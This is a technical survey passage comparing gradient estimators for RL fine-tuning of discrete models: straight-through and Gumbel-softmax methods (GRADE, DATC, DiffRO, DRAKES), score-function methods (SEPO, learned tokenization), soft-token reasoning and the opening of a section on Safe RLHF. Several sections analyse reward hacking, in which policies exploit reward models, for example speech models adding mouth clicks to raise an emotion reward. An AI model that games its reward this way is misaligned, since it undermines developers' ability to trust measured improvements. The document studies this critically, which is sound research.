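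A gap of this size is plausible because τ stayed close to 2 for the whole run. GRADE applies Gumbel-softmax to the 256 most likely tokens. If the policy gives one of them a probability of 90% and spreads the other 10% evenly over the rest, the mixture at τ = 2 typically gives the favored token only about an eighth of the weight. The reward model then receives a blend of many tokens, and so does the policy when it produces the next token.

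The gap also reversed the ranking of the mixture variant and PPO. In Nel's significance tests, which use training rewards, the mixture variant scored well below PPO (p < 0.001). On real text it scored higher, 0.590 to PPO's 0.510, so choosing between them by training reward alone would have meant discarding the better model.

The gap does not explain why the mixture variant trained poorly, since its gradients were also extremely unstable, with norms that sometimes exceeded 200. Nel attributes the instability to a mismatch between soft and hard tokens, but this variant uses mixtures in both the forward and backward passes. The instability also contradicts the paper's theoretical claim that Gumbel-softmax gradients never vary more than REINFORCE's. The length of the backward path is not enough to explain it, because the stable straight-through variant backpropagates through the same number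 of generation steps. The reward model may have steep, erratic slopes at inputs unlike any real token.

#### What the straight-through result shows

The straight-through variant has the highest test reward by a wide margin, and with 25,000 test prompts, the standard error of each average is only about 0.002. But Nel reports no repeated runs, so the comparison does not show how much the result depends on the random seed. The significance tests do not measure this either, because they treat successive steps of one run as independent.

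The paper gives no score for the untrained model, so the size of the improvement is uncertain. REINFORCE scored 0.617 with a KL divergence from the reference model that Nel describes as near zero. If the divergence was very close to zero, the untrained model must have scored almost as high. However, a divergence of 0.1 would also look like zero on a plot whose values reach about 12, and it could change the average of a reward between 0 and 1 by up to 0.22.

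The straight-through policy moved furthest from the reference, with a divergence of about 10 to 12. With β = 0.1, a divergence of 11 subtracts 1.1 from the training objective, more than the largest possible reward of 1. The trained policy would then score lower on the objective than the untrained model, yet Nel reports that the loss fell continuously. Either the plotted divergence is not the one in the loss, or it was already high at the start.

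A fairer test would compare the methods at equal distances from the reference. All four used the same learning rate, at which REINFORCE hardly moved the model from the reference, so a higher rate might have closed some of the gap.

Nel credits the result to low gradient variance, but the reported spreads are not enough to establish this. The optimizer, AdamW, rescales each parameter's gradient by its recent size, so multiplying every gradient by a constant would barely change training. The spread therefore matters relative to the average gradient, which the paper does not report. Nel also takes the rise from 0.686 in validation to 0.763 in testing as a sign of good generalization. A simpler explanation is that the model kept improving after the last validation, since validation ran every 100 steps and the test came after step 250.

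The most serious limitation is that Nel evaluated the policy only with the sentiment classifier used to train it, without human raters, a second classifier or a measure of fluency. A policy that had learned to repeat stock praise could score just as well, and a large move away from the reference makes that more likely. The result shows that straight-through gradients can raise a learned reward on real samples, but not that the text improved.

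### DATC: using the gradient only to weight tokens

Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Direction-Aware Token Credit Assignment with Reward-Model Gradients*, use the reward gradient in a more limited way. They start from Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a policy-gradient method that samples several responses to each prompt. A response's advantage A is its reward minus the group average, divided by a measure of the group's spread. GRPO makes every token in an above-average response more likely and every token in a below-average one less likely, with the same weight on each token. DATC varies these weights in four steps:

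1. Feed the sampled response to the reward model and use a plain straight-through gradient to find g_t, the change in the logits at position t that would raise the reward fastest.
2. Compute k_t, the change in the logits that would make the sampled token more likely fastest.
3. Take the inner product d_t = g_t · k_t. It is positive when, according to the gradient, making the sampled token more likely would raise the reward.
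4. Give position t a weight proportional to exp(A · d_t/κ), scaled so that the weights average 1.

The method sets κ separately for each response to keep the weights between 0.25 and 4. It reinforces a token in a good response more if the gradient also favors that token, and suppresses a token in a bad response more if the gradient also disfavors it.

All the weights are positive, so the reward gradient can never turn reinforcement of a sampled token into suppression, but it can still bias the average update. Suppose two tokens are equally likely and have no effect on the reward, but the reward model's gradient favors the first whichever one is sampled. Under GRPO, the updates at that position average out to zero. DATC gives more weight to the updates that happen to favor the first token than to those that favor the second, so the policy drifts toward the first. The bounds on the weights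 limit this bias but don't remove it.

#### Results and ablations

Hu and colleagues trained models from two families, starting in each family from a briefly fine-tuned base model and from an instruction-tuned model. They used 2,000 prompts with eight responses each. The table gives win rates on two benchmarks, as judged by GPT-4.1, and the standard deviation over three seeds for DATC.

| Starting model | AlpacaEval, GRPO | AlpacaEval, DATC | Arena-Hard, GRPO | Arena-Hard, DATC |
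|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B-Base | 37.4% | 49.6 ± 1.1% | 28.5% | 39.3 ± 1.8% |
| Qwen3-14B-Instruct | 72.8% | 73.7 ± 1.6% | 73.6% | 74.9 ± 1.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Base | 9.7% | 12.6 ± 0.9% | 2.8% | 5.1 ± 0.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 21.6% | 27.1 ± 1.3% | 8.4% | 9.4 ± 0.6% |

The gains are large for Qwen3-14B-Base and smaller than one standard deviation for Qwen3-14B-Instruct. DATC added 5.7% to 9.1% to the GPU time.

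Human raters also preferred DATC on Qwen3-14B-Base. Seven people chose the best of four anonymous responses to each of 120 new prompts. DATC won 65.0% of the prompts and GRPO 16.7%. P2T, which uses reward-model gradients to estimate the effect of replacing each token, won 15.0%, and RED, which splits the reward according to how the score changes as the response grows, won 3.3%. Unlike GRADE, DATC therefore has support from judges that played no part in training.

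The ablations, also on Qwen3-14B-Base, show that uneven weights are harmful unless they go to the right tokens. Shuffling each response's weights among its positions reduced the AlpacaEval win rate from 49.6% to 32.6%, below GRPO's 37.4%. Capping the weights at 2 gave a win rate of 41.5%, and capping them at 8 gave 46.0%.

Another ablation kept the lengths of g_t and k_t but ignored the angle between them. The win rate fell to 1.5%, compared with 7.0% before reinforcement learning, so positive weights alone do not make a method safe. The win rate probably fell because k_t is longer for unlikely tokens. Without the angle, the method strongly reinforces unlikely tokens in good responses and only weakly suppresses them in bad ones, so the policy drifts toward unlikely tokens.

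Hu and colleagues also checked whether the gain that DATC predicts for each update matches the gain after a real parameter step. The rank correlation over 100 batches was 0.62. But both quantities use the same straight-through gradient, so the check does not test whether that gradient predicts changes in the actual reward. The experiments also do not include a policy trained directly on the reward gradient, so they do not show whether GRADE's approach would work on the same task.

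### DiffRO and CosyVoice 3 in speech

In Alibaba's CosyVoice systems, a language model turns text into a sequence of speech tokens, and two further models turn the tokens into sound. *Differentiable Reward Optimization for LLM based TTS system* (Gao, Du and Zhang, 2025) describes DiffRO, which computes the reward from the speech tokens and skips the compute-intensive conversion to sound. The reward model is a speech recognizer that reads tokens, and the reward is the log-probability it gives to the original text. Du, Gao and colleagues (2025) use the same method in a larger system in *CosyVoice 3*. In their equations, each token is sampled given earlier tokens from a fixed sequence, so the gradient reflects a token's direct effect on the reward but not its effect on later tokens.

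The following table gives error rates on a common benchmark, which uses separate speech recognizers to transcribe the finished audio. The rates are per character for Chinese and per word for English.

| Model | Chinese | English | Difficult Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| CosyVoice 2 | 1.56% | 2.75% | 6.91% |
| CosyVoice 2 with DiffRO | 0.78% | 1.89% | 5.58% |
| CosyVoice 2, fine-tuned on five speakers | 1.50% | 4.26% | 7.90% |
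| The same with DPO | 1.27% | 3.28% | 6.74% |
| The same with DiffRO | 1.09% | 2.57% | 5.83% |
| CosyVoice 3 (0.5B) | 1.16% | 2.02% | 6.08% |
| CosyVoice 3 (0.5B) with DiffRO | 0.75% | 1.76% | 5.09% |

DiffRO lowered the error rate in every case and did better than DPO. The recognizers used to measure errors differ from the reward model, so the improvement is not specific to the model that supplied the gradient. But CosyVoice 3 with DiffRO has lower error rates than recordings of real people, which have rates of 1.26% in Chinese and 2.14% in English. Below these human rates, fewer errors may only mean that the speech suits recognizers. CosyVoice 3 also became slightly worse at imitating the target speaker, with similarity falling from 0.718 to 0.695 in English.

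DiffRO can also reward emotion. In Gao and colleagues' tests in Chinese, the share of clips meant to sound sad that the classifier emotion2vec labeled as sad rose from 52% to 76%. This is weak evidence of improvement because emotion2vec had also labeled the emotions in the reward model's training data, so a policy that learned to exploit its mistakes would also score well. Du and colleagues also use emotion2vec to evaluate CosyVoice 3, and their listener ratings do not compare the system with and without DiffRO.

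#### When the reward moves but the sound does not

Gao and colleagues also trained the model to produce speech at a chosen quality level, including deliberately poor speech. They scored the speech tokens with the reward model and the finished audio with a separate quality model, then converted the audio back into tokens and scored those with the reward model too.

| Target quality | Reward model, original tokens | Separate model, audio | Reward model, re-encoded audio |
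|---|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 3.82 | 3.84 | 3.88 |
| 2 | 2.20 | 3.77 | 3.47 |
| 3 | 3.14 | 3.81 | 3.66 |
| 4 | 3.96 | 3.86 | 3.92 |

With a target of 2, the reward model's score for the tokens fell by 1.62, but the measured quality of the audio fell by only 0.07. Gao and colleagues attribute this gap to the models that produce the sound, which were trained on clean recordings and remove most of the noise encoded in the tokens. The re-encoded scores support this explanation, since the same reward model gave 2.20 to the original tokens and 3.47 to tokens made from the audio. Most of the difference therefore arose during the conversion to sound.

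In this case training followed the reward closely, but the reward measured an intermediate product that listeners never hear. This is a form of reward-model error that a lower τ or a better gradient estimator would not correct.

#### The same goal with policy gradients

*Explore the Reinforcement Learning for the LLM based ASR and TTS system* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2025) compares DiffRO with GRPO on CosyVoice 2, using recognition accuracy as the reward for both. The paper specifies the hard form of Gumbel-softmax, in which the reward model receives single tokens, so DiffRO's output has no relaxation gap.

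| Method | Chinese errors | Chinese speaker similarity | English errors | English speaker similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 4.28% | 77.64 | 6.07% | 70.87 |
| GRPO | 3.71% | 77.26 | 5.97% | 70.26 |
| DiffRO | 3.42% | 77.00 | 5.69% | 70.01 |
| Both, with filtering | 3.38% | 76.73 | 5.40% | 69.97 |
| Both, with filtering and a duration reward | 3.33% | 77.37 | 5.28% | 70.41 |

DiffRO reduced errors more than GRPO did, but it also reduced speaker similarity more. Differentiating through tokens does not appear to cause the larger loss. In Chinese, both methods lost about 0.7 points of similarity for each percentage point of error removed, and in English GRPO lost more per point than DiffRO. Recognition accuracy depends little on whose voice it is, so any method that optimizes it can reduce speaker similarity.

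The duration reward addresses another side effect. Earlier work found that speech models slow down during reinforcement learning because slow speech is easier to recognize. The reward penalizes responses whose length differs from the group's median, which prevented the slowdown and restored some of the lost similarity.

Gao and colleagues found that backpropagating from the reward could be harmful on samples that repeated tokens and never produced a stop token. Combining GRPO and DiffRO without filtering the samples raised the English error rate to 6.24%, above the starting model's. Applying DiffRO only to samples with above-average rewards lowered it to 5.40%. DiffRO was more stable in long runs, while GRPO deteriorated rapidly after about 1,500 steps.

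### RRPO and the artifacts in emotional speech

In *RRPO*, Wang, Gao and colleagues (2025) tested DiffRO's emotion reward with human listeners. They used CosyVoice 2 and 10,000 recordings of one Mandarin speaker, hand-labeled for five emotions. They found that DiffRO's policy learned to produce mouth clicks and harsh plosives (the bursts in sounds such as "p" and "t"), which raised the reward but made the speech worse. Twenty native speakers rated 50 utterances from each system from 1 to 5. The table gives 95% intervals in parentheses.

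| System | Emotion | Naturalness |
|---|---|---|
| CosyVoice 2 | 3.27 (3.18–3.36) | 3.65 (3.59–3.71) |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 3.52 (3.46–3.58) | 3.72 (3.65–3.79) |
| DiffRO | 3.65 (3.54–3.76) | 3.61 (3.48–3.74) |
| RRPO | 3.78 (3.70–3.86) | 3.81 (3.72–3.90) |

DiffRO clearly raised the emotion rating over the starting model, but the evidence that it reduced naturalness is weaker than Wang and colleagues suggest. They call its naturalness rating of 3.61 "substantially lower" than the 3.72 for supervised fine-tuning, but the two intervals overlap between 3.65 and 3.74. If the ratings are independent, the difference is 0.11 ± 0.15, which is compatible with no loss. The same listeners probably rated every system, so a paired analysis could be more precise. The audible artifacts make it likely that DiffRO harmed naturalness, but the ratings alone do not establish it.

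RRPO keeps DiffRO's optimization but changes how the reward model is trained. Label smoothing replaces each all-or-nothing emotion label with a slightly less certain one. A form of mixup overlays segments of two recordings and trains the model to predict a blend of their labels. Adversarial training shifts the model's internal representation in the direction that hurts its prediction most, then trains it to predict the correct label despite the shift. On ESD, an emotion dataset not used in this training, the reward model's accuracy rose from 64.4% to 81.7%.

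The resulting policy was 0.20 ± 0.16 points more natural than DiffRO's, by the same approximate calculation. Since the relaxation stayed the same, the improvement must come from the change to the reward model, but regularization may not explain all of it. The baseline reward model's accuracy on another dataset, IEMOCAP, is 66.0%, exactly the figure Gao, Du and Zhang reported for DiffRO's original reward model. The baseline therefore appears to be that original model, without fine-tuning on the 10,000 human-labeled recordings. If so, RRPO's reward model was trained with better labels, from the target speaker, as well as with regularization. A comparison with a reward model fine-tuned on the same recordings without regularization would show how much each contributed.

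### Telling the three errors apart

Reward-model error fits the speech artifacts better than a relaxation gap or gradient bias does. A relaxation gap means that mixtures of tokens score differently from real samples, but DiffRO's reward model takes single tokens as input. Gradient bias pushes the policy toward tokens that do not raise the reward, so by itself it should make the reward stall or fall. Wang and colleagues instead describe clicks raising the reward while the speech got worse. They publish no reward scores for the trained policies, however, so the argument against gradient bias depends on their description.

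RRPO's success does not rule out gradient bias. Smoothing a reward model can also make it closer to linear, and the straight-through gradient is exact for linear rewards. Mixup, for example, trains the model to change its output gradually between examples. RRPO may therefore have made the reward harder to exploit and also made its gradient a better estimate of the effect of changing a token.

None of these studies measured gradient bias directly. The higher rewards in GRADE and the lower error rates in speech show that the bias did not prevent training from working, but a gradient that is right at most positions can still push some tokens the wrong way. GRADE also had no independent judge, so reward-model error went unmeasured. Of the three errors, its results show only the relaxation gap in the mixture variant.

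A more decisive experiment would train policies with both GRPO and DiffRO against the original emotion reward model, then against the regularized one. Listeners would rate all four policies at similar levels of reward, since DiffRO tends to optimize further in the same number of steps. If the clicks appeared with the original reward model under both methods, the reward model would be the cause. If they appeared only under DiffRO, gradient bias would be the more likely cause. Gao, Li and colleagues have already compared the two methods on one system, but they used a reward for pronunciation, not for the emotional speech in which the artifacts appeared.

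## Avoiding the relaxation: policy gradients and other unbiased estimators

A policy gradient estimates how a model's expected reward would change with its parameters, using only the rewards of sampled outputs. It leaves the sampling step discrete, so there is no relaxation gap, and in its basic form the estimate is unbiased. However, the estimate is noisy. Policy gradients outscored a Gumbel-softmax method on most measures of a DNA design task, and beat straight-through methods at learning where tokens should begin and end. In GRADE's experiment on film reviews, though, straight-through gradients beat the policy gradient methods PPO and REINFORCE.

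### The score-function estimator

Suppose a policy π draws an output y and receives a reward r(y). The expected reward is the sum of π(y) · r(y) over all outputs. Only π depends on the parameters, so the gradient is the sum of r(y) · ∇π(y). Since ∇π(y) = π(y) · ∇log π(y), this equals

∇E[r(y)] = E[r(y) · ∇log π(y)].

The right-hand side is an average over the policy's own samples, so a developer can estimate it by drawing outputs, multiplying each output's reward by the gradient of its log-probability, and averaging the results. Statisticians call ∇log π(y) the score function, and the method is also known as REINFORCE. The reward enters only as a number, so it need not be differentiable.

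The two-outcome example from the section on sampling tokens shows both the strength and the weakness of this method. In that example, b is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. The loss is 0.3025 when b is 1 and 0.2025 when b is 0, so the true gradient with respect to p is 0.1. The score-function estimate is 0.3025/p when b is 1 and −0.2025/(1 − p) when b is 0, and its expected value is 0.1 for any p between 0 and 1. The table gives the mean and standard deviation of a single estimate.

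| Estimator | p = 0.5 | p = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain straight-through | 0.10 ± 1.00 | −0.88 ± 0.20 |
| Score function | 0.10 ± 0.51 | 0.10 ± 3.03 |
| Score function, average loss as baseline | 0.10 ± 0.00 | 0.10 ± 0.98 |

At p = 0.01, the straight-through estimate is fairly precise but has the wrong sign, and averaging more draws would not correct the sign. The score-function estimate is right on average, but needs about 920 draws to reduce its standard error to the size of the gradient.

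#### Baselines

Adding 10 to both losses would leave the true gradient at 0.1, but at p = 0.5 the two possible estimates would become 20.6 and −20.4. A baseline removes this kind of noise by subtracting a number c from every reward or loss. This does not bias the gradient as long as c does not depend on the output being scored. The average of c · ∇log π(y) is then c times the gradient of the total probability, which is zero because the total probability is always 1. In the example, using the average loss as the baseline cuts the number of draws needed at p = 0.01 from about 920 to 97.

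With several responses to the same prompt, each response's baseline can be the average reward of the others. GRPO's group average includes the response itself, which only shrinks the gradient by a constant factor. But GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, so it no longer follows the gradient of the expected reward. If rewards are 0 or 1 and groups are large, this division gives extra weight to prompts that the model almost always or almost never gets right. PPO also adds bias through clipping, which limits how much a single update can gain from changing an output's probability. So the policy gradients that developers use in practice avoid relaxation but are not strictly unbiased.

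Nor does an unbiased gradient protect against reward-model error, since it is unbiased only for the reward that the developer supplies.

### DRAKES and SEPO on the same DNA task

The two approaches have both been applied to the design of enhancers, short stretches of DNA that increase the activity of genes. DRAKES and SEPO start from the same discrete diffusion model, which gradually fills in 200 masked positions with the four letters of DNA. The reward is the enhancer activity that a neural network predicts for the human cell line HepG2. The underlying dataset has laboratory measurements for about 700,000 sequences.

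#### Backpropagating through the sampling steps

*Fine-Tuning Discrete Diffusion Models via Reward Optimization* (Wang, Uehara and colleagues, 2024) introduced DRAKES, which replaces the sampled letters with Gumbel-softmax mixtures and backpropagates the reward through the sampling steps, with a KL penalty toward the pretrained model. At the last step, it switches to straight-through Gumbel, so the reward model receives whole letters as one-hot inputs, with a 1 for the chosen letter and 0 for the others. Wang and colleagues report, without figures, that this improved performance, and explain that the reward model had trained only on one-hot inputs. GRADE's mixture variant probably suffered from the same mismatch between mixtures and the reward model's training inputs.

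Long backward paths made training harder. Sampling takes 128 steps, but the main experiments backpropagate through only the last 50. With 75 steps, predicted activity fell from 5.61 to 4.61, and the share of sequences that passed an independent check fell from 92.5% to 52.8%. With 25 steps, both measures rose (to 6.17 and 95.9%), but the sequences resembled natural enhancers less. The temperature schedule mattered much less, as a constant τ gave an activity of 5.89 and a pass rate of 91.6%.

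#### Using only the reward's value

Zekri and Boullé (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Discrete Diffusion Models with Policy Gradient Methods*, apply policy gradients to the same model. Their method, SEPO, has to work around the fact that a diffusion model does not directly provide the probability q(x) of a finished sequence. It provides ratios q(y)/q(x) between sequences. SEPO uses the identity

Σ_y q(y) · ∇log[q(y)/q(x)] = −∇log q(x).

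The ratios determine the score function because the average of ∇log q(y) under q is zero, which is also why subtracting a baseline does not bias the gradient.

The implementation is only approximately unbiased. The identity sums over all sequences, but the network provides ratios only for those that differ from x in one position. SEPO must also estimate each q(y) by importance sampling, which is unbiased only in the limit of many samples, and it clips its updates as PPO does. Zekri and Boullé list the computation required for this inner sampling as a limitation, since the method must resample for every neighbor of every sequence.

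#### Results and tests for over-optimization

Four measures appear in both papers:

- Predicted activity comes from a second network, trained on different chromosomes from the one that supplies the reward.
- Accessibility is the share of sequences that a separate classifier labels as open to the proteins that read DNA, as active enhancers should be.
- The 3-mer correlation compares how often each three-letter combination appears in the generated sequences and in the most active 0.1% of the dataset.
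- The log-likelihood measures how probable the sequences are under the pretrained model.

The figures below are from Zekri and Boullé and are averaged over three seeds. The last row adds corrector steps, which are extra rounds of sampling intended to improve the sequences.

| Method | Predicted activity | Accessibility | 3-mer correlation | Log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained model | 0.17 | 1.5% | −0.061 | −261.0 |
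| DRAKES without KL penalty | 6.44 | 82.5% | 0.307 | −281.6 |
| DRAKES | 5.61 | 92.5% | 0.887 | −264.0 |
| SEPO | 7.55 | 99.5% | 0.500 | −243.8 |
| SEPO with corrector steps | 7.64 | 99.9% | 0.638 | −248.2 |

Predicted activity is a weak test of over-optimization, even though it comes from a second network. Wang and colleagues point out that many regions on different chromosomes are similar, so the two networks probably share mistakes. The accessibility classifier is more independent because it was trained on a different kind of measurement. Removing the KL penalty from DRAKES raises predicted activity but lowers accessibility by 10 percentage points. A guidance method in the same comparison raised predicted activity to 3.30, but its accessibility was 0%.

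SEPO does better than DRAKES on the accessibility test, so its higher predicted activity is probably not just an exploit of the reward model. The 3-mer correlation is less favorable to SEPO. Zekri and Boullé argue that this measure reflects surface similarity more than function. They may be right, but the correlation also fell sharply for DRAKES without its KL penalty. SEPO's high log-likelihood is not clear evidence that its sequences are natural, either. They are more probable than the pretrained model's own samples, which can happen when a model concentrates on a few typical or repetitive patterns. Neither paper tested its sequences in a laboratory.

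SEPO and DRAKES also differ in their use of a KL penalty toward the pretrained model, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the gradient estimator. The penalty is optional in SEPO, while DRAKES's main result depends on it. SEPO beats unpenalized DRAKES on all four measures, but penalized DRAKES remains closest to natural enhancers. Comparing both methods at several penalty strengths would be fairer. *Diffusion Alignment as Variational Expectation-Maximization* (2025) comes closer to this by plotting reward against diversity, naturalness and accessibility for DRAKES and several reinforcement-learning methods.

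DRAKES's protein experiment shows more clearly what the penalty prevents. The task was to design stable proteins that fold into a given shape. Without the penalty, the evaluation model predicted that every sequence would be stable, but according to a separate structure predictor, only 34.1% would fold correctly. With the penalty, 86.4% were predicted to be stable and 91.8% to fold correctly, and 78.6% met both criteria.

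Later work confirms that policy gradients have a practical advantage on the DNA task. *Reinforcement Learning with Discrete Diffusion Policies for Combinatorial Action Spaces* (2025) avoids backpropagating through the sampling steps, which reduced memory use from DRAKES's 66.4 GB to 10.6 GB and computing time from 268 minutes to 97. But reward gradients can do better than DRAKES. *Plug-and-Play Guidance for Discrete Diffusion Models via Gradient-Informed Logit Correction* (2026) uses them without any fine-tuning and reports higher predicted activity and accessibility. Comparisons are complicated because papers use the name "DRAKES" for different versions. In *GeMPO* (2026), it means the version without the KL penalty, which scores higher on predicted activity but shows signs of over-optimization.

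### Learning where tokens begin and end

Language models usually receive text that a fixed algorithm has already divided into tokens. *You Can Learn Tokenization End-to-End with Reinforcement Learning* (Dauncey and Wattenhofer, 2026) lets the model choose the divisions itself. The model reads bytes, decides after each one whether to draw a boundary, and processes the resulting chunks in its main layers. Earlier methods trained these discrete decisions with straight-through estimators.

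The new method treats the boundaries as actions and the accuracy of the model's next-byte predictions as the reward. The gradient then consists of the ordinary training gradient, computed with the boundaries held fixed, and a score-function gradient for the boundaries.

Plain REINFORCE was too noisy to learn efficiently, so Dauncey and Wattenhofer made three changes:

1. They subtract a baseline from each byte's reward, namely how well the model's early layers predict that byte before the boundaries have any effect.
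2. They give less weight to later rewards, multiplying by 0.99 for each further byte. A reward 69 bytes after a boundary counts half as much as an immediate one.
3. They subtract the batch average at each position.

The second change adds some bias, because a boundary's distant effects count for too little, but it greatly reduces the noise.

They trained models with 147 million parameters on web text, aiming for one boundary every five bytes. The table gives the loss on held-out text in bits per byte, where lower is better. The standard error of each figure is 0.003.

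| How the model gets its boundaries | Bits per byte |
|---|---|
| Evenly spaced | 1.376 |
| Straight-through, Nawrot and colleagues' method | 1.372 |
| Straight-through, H-Net | 1.386 |
| Conventional tokenizer | 1.299 |
| Score function | 1.297 |
| Score function, simpler boundary rule | 1.280 |

Neither straight-through method did much better than evenly spaced boundaries, and H-Net did slightly worse. The score-function method matched a conventional tokenizer and learned to put most boundaries at spaces, although nothing in its design favored them. On Python code, a 90-million-parameter version reached a validation loss of 0.568 bits per byte, compared with 0.769 for H-Net.

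These results are strong evidence for policy gradients at this scale, but the models are small. The web-text runs used about 2 × 10^18 arithmetic operations, and earlier work found advantages for this type of architecture over ordinary token-based models only above 10^21. The standard errors also appear to reflect variation in the test text, not variation between training runs. Repeated runs would be useful, because the simpler boundary rule, which ignores recent boundaries, beat the full method by 0.017, much more than the 0.002 difference between the full method and the conventional tokenizer.

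The task also suits policy gradients unusually well. Every byte provides its own reward, so a boundary's effects show up soon after it. In RLHF, by contrast, a response of several hundred tokens often receives a single reward at the end.

### Other unbiased estimators

Several methods reduce the variance of the score-function estimator without adding bias. REBAR and RELAX use a relaxation as a control variate, so it affects only the variance. ARM and DisARM, which apply to binary choices, compare the rewards of paired samples.

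Sornwanee (2026), in *Unbiased Single-Queried Gradient for Combinatorial Objective*, derives a family of estimators that evaluate the objective only once per gradient. For a binary choice that equals 1 with probability x, the simplest version flips a fair coin to decide where to evaluate the objective Q. On heads it multiplies Q(1) by 2x, and on tails it multiplies Q(0) by 2(1 − x). The average is x · Q(1) + (1 − x) · Q(0), which is the expected value of Q. The derivative with respect to x is 2Q(1) on heads and −2Q(0) on tails, which averages to the true gradient, Q(1) − Q(0). This works because x affects only the multiplier and not the coin, so for a given flip the result changes smoothly with x.

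Suppose Q(0) = 0 and Q(1) = 1. The variance of REINFORCE is then (1 − x)/x, which is 99 at x = 0.01, while the new estimator's variance is 1 for every x. But REINFORCE has the lower variance when x is above 0.5, with a variance of 0.11 at x = 0.9.

The coin-flip version has a serious problem when there are many choices. It samples every combination equally often, regardless of the policy's probabilities, and corrects for this by multiplying the weights of all the choices. If a policy puts nearly all its probability on one option in each of 30 choices, the coins match that combination about once in a billion tries, and the match receives an enormous weight. Language models often put nearly all their probability on one next token, so this version would not work for long text. Sornwanee also proves, under some conditions on the noise, that no estimator of this simple form can draw its samples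 from the policy itself.

The experiments are small proofs of concept with 10 to 30 binary choices. REINFORCE tended to get stuck at a solution worth 3, while the new estimators found the best value, 18. RELAX tended to do better still, but it has to learn its control variate. However, the problem is easy for random search, because with 30 choices, any combination with between 12 and 18 ones scores 18, and about 80% of random draws fall in that range.

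### Reasoning with soft tokens

The methods so far use mixtures of tokens only to carry gradients during training. Some researchers instead want the model to reason with mixtures. A reasoning model usually writes a chain of thought in ordinary tokens before answering. With soft tokens, each new input is a probability-weighted mixture of tokens, which might let the model keep several lines of reasoning open at once.

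A chain of soft tokens involves no random choice, so there is no log-probability for a policy gradient to use. Backpropagating through the whole chain is possible but takes so much memory that one earlier method, Coconut, was limited to six soft tokens. Butt, Kwiatkowski and colleagues (2025), in *Soft Tokens, Hard Truths*, solve this by adding Gaussian noise to each mixture. If h is the mixture and h̃ is the noisy version, the log-probability is

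−‖h̃ − h‖² / (2σ²) + constant,

where σ is the size of the noise. The gradient moves h toward noisy inputs that led to better-than-average answers and away from those that led to worse ones. This is a valid policy gradient for a model that thinks in noisy mixtures, and it worked for chains of hundreds of tokens. It is not the gradient for the same model thinking in ordinary tokens.

Butt and colleagues trained small Llama and Qwen models on math problems using ordinary tokens, soft tokens, or "fuzzy" tokens, which are almost exactly ordinary embeddings with noise added. They then tested each trained model with all three kinds. Ordinary tokens generally worked best at test time, even for models trained on soft ones, so the experiments did not find a benefit from reasoning with soft tokens after training.

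The table gives accuracy on the MATH-500 benchmark with ordinary tokens. The first figure in each cell is the accuracy of a single attempt that always takes the most likely token, and the second is the share of problems solved at least once in 32 random attempts.

| Model and training data | Before training | Ordinary tokens | Fuzzy tokens | Soft tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3B, MATH | 38.0% / 82.0% | 49.1% / 78.7% | 48.5% / 81.5% | 44.5% / 82.2% |
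| Qwen 3B, MATH | 29.0% / 81.0% | 59.0% / 83.6% | 58.1% / 84.4% | 54.7% / 84.4% |
| Llama 8B, GSM8K | 44.4% / 79.8% | 20.2% / 45.4% | 44.6% / 83.1% | 44.7% / 83.9% |

The paper describes single-attempt accuracy as broadly comparable, which is fair for fuzzy tokens, but soft-token training scored more than 4 points below ordinary training in the first two rows. A relaxation gap could explain this, since soft-trained models had to switch from mixtures to ordinary tokens, while fuzzy-trained models had trained on inputs very close to ordinary tokens.

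Soft and fuzzy training did better than ordinary training over 32 attempts, mainly on the Llama models. They also avoided the collapse in the third row, where ordinary training on GSM8K, a set of easier problems, more than halved the 8B model's accuracy on MATH-500. But for Llama 3B, the soft-trained model's 82.2% over 32 attempts is almost the same as the untrained model's 82.0%, so soft training preserved variety here without adding to it. Soft and fuzzy training may simply have changed the model less. Adding a stronger KL penalty to ordinary training would show whether a smaller change alone gives the same benefit.

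*SofT-GRPO* (2025) instead adds Gumbel noise to the logits and passes them through Gumbel-softmax, so each input remains a weighted average of real token embeddings. The noisy logits have a known probability density, which again gives a valid policy gradient. When soft tokens were also used at test time, the method beat ordinary GRPO slightly on single attempts and by a larger margin over 32 attempts. That comparison did not include switching to ordinary tokens at test time, so it does not conflict with Butt and colleagues' findings.

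### When each approach fits

Policy gradients are the natural choice when the reward comes from running code, checking a proof or asking a person. They also suit learned reward models whose gradients are unreliable between real tokens, and long generation processes that would take too much memory to backpropagate through. They work best when sampling takes little compute, or when rewards arrive soon after the choices that caused them.

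These estimators learn only from outputs the policy produces, which is their main weakness. If a good response has a probability of 1 in 10,000, a group of 32 samples will miss it 99.7% of the time. A reward gradient can raise the probability of tokens that were never sampled, which makes relaxations attractive when good outputs are rare and the reward model is smooth and accurate. DiffRO's speech systems, where a recognizer scored the tokens directly, came close to these conditions.

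Relaxations also have an advantage when a model makes many discrete choices at once. In a mixture-of-experts model, for example, each token passes through only a few of the network's components, and a router chooses which ones. Dauncey and Wattenhofer note that the router makes too many decisions per token for the score function to be practical, while straight-through methods have worked well.

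## Safety limits: when a hard constraint becomes an average or a penalty

A developer may want a model never to give an unsafe response, or to give one at most 1% of the time. Safety training usually limits only the average harmfulness of the model's responses, so many very safe responses can offset a few dangerous ones. In experiments from 2024 and 2026, methods that penalized only the unsafe responses, or only the worst few percent, produced fewer violations than a limit on the average. All of these methods still depend on a learned model to identify unsafe responses.

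### Safe RLHF and its average-cost limit

Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, introduced the approach that most later work extends or tries to correct. They train a reward model for helpfulness and a separate cost model for harmfulness. Annotators also label each response as safe or unsafe, and an extra term in the cost model's loss pushes safe responses below zero and unsafe ones above it. The intended rule is that every response y to every prompt x satisfies

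C(x, y) ≤ 0.

Because reinforcement learning cannot easily guarantee this for all possible responses, Dai and colleagues limit the average instead:

E[C(x, y)] + d ≤ 0.

A larger d makes the limit stricter. In their three rounds of training, the limits on average cost were 0, −3 and −3.

The Lagrangian method turns this limit into a penalty whose weight changes during training. If J_R is the average reward and J_C is the left-hand side of the constraint, the method solves

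min over the policy, max over λ ≥ 0, of −J_R + λ · J_C.

The weight λ is called the multiplier, or dual variable. The policy's parameters are the primal variables, so methods that update both are called primal–dual. The policy update treats each response as if its reward were R − λC, divided by 1 + λ to keep the scale steady. The multiplier update is

log λ_new = log λ + η · λ · J_C,

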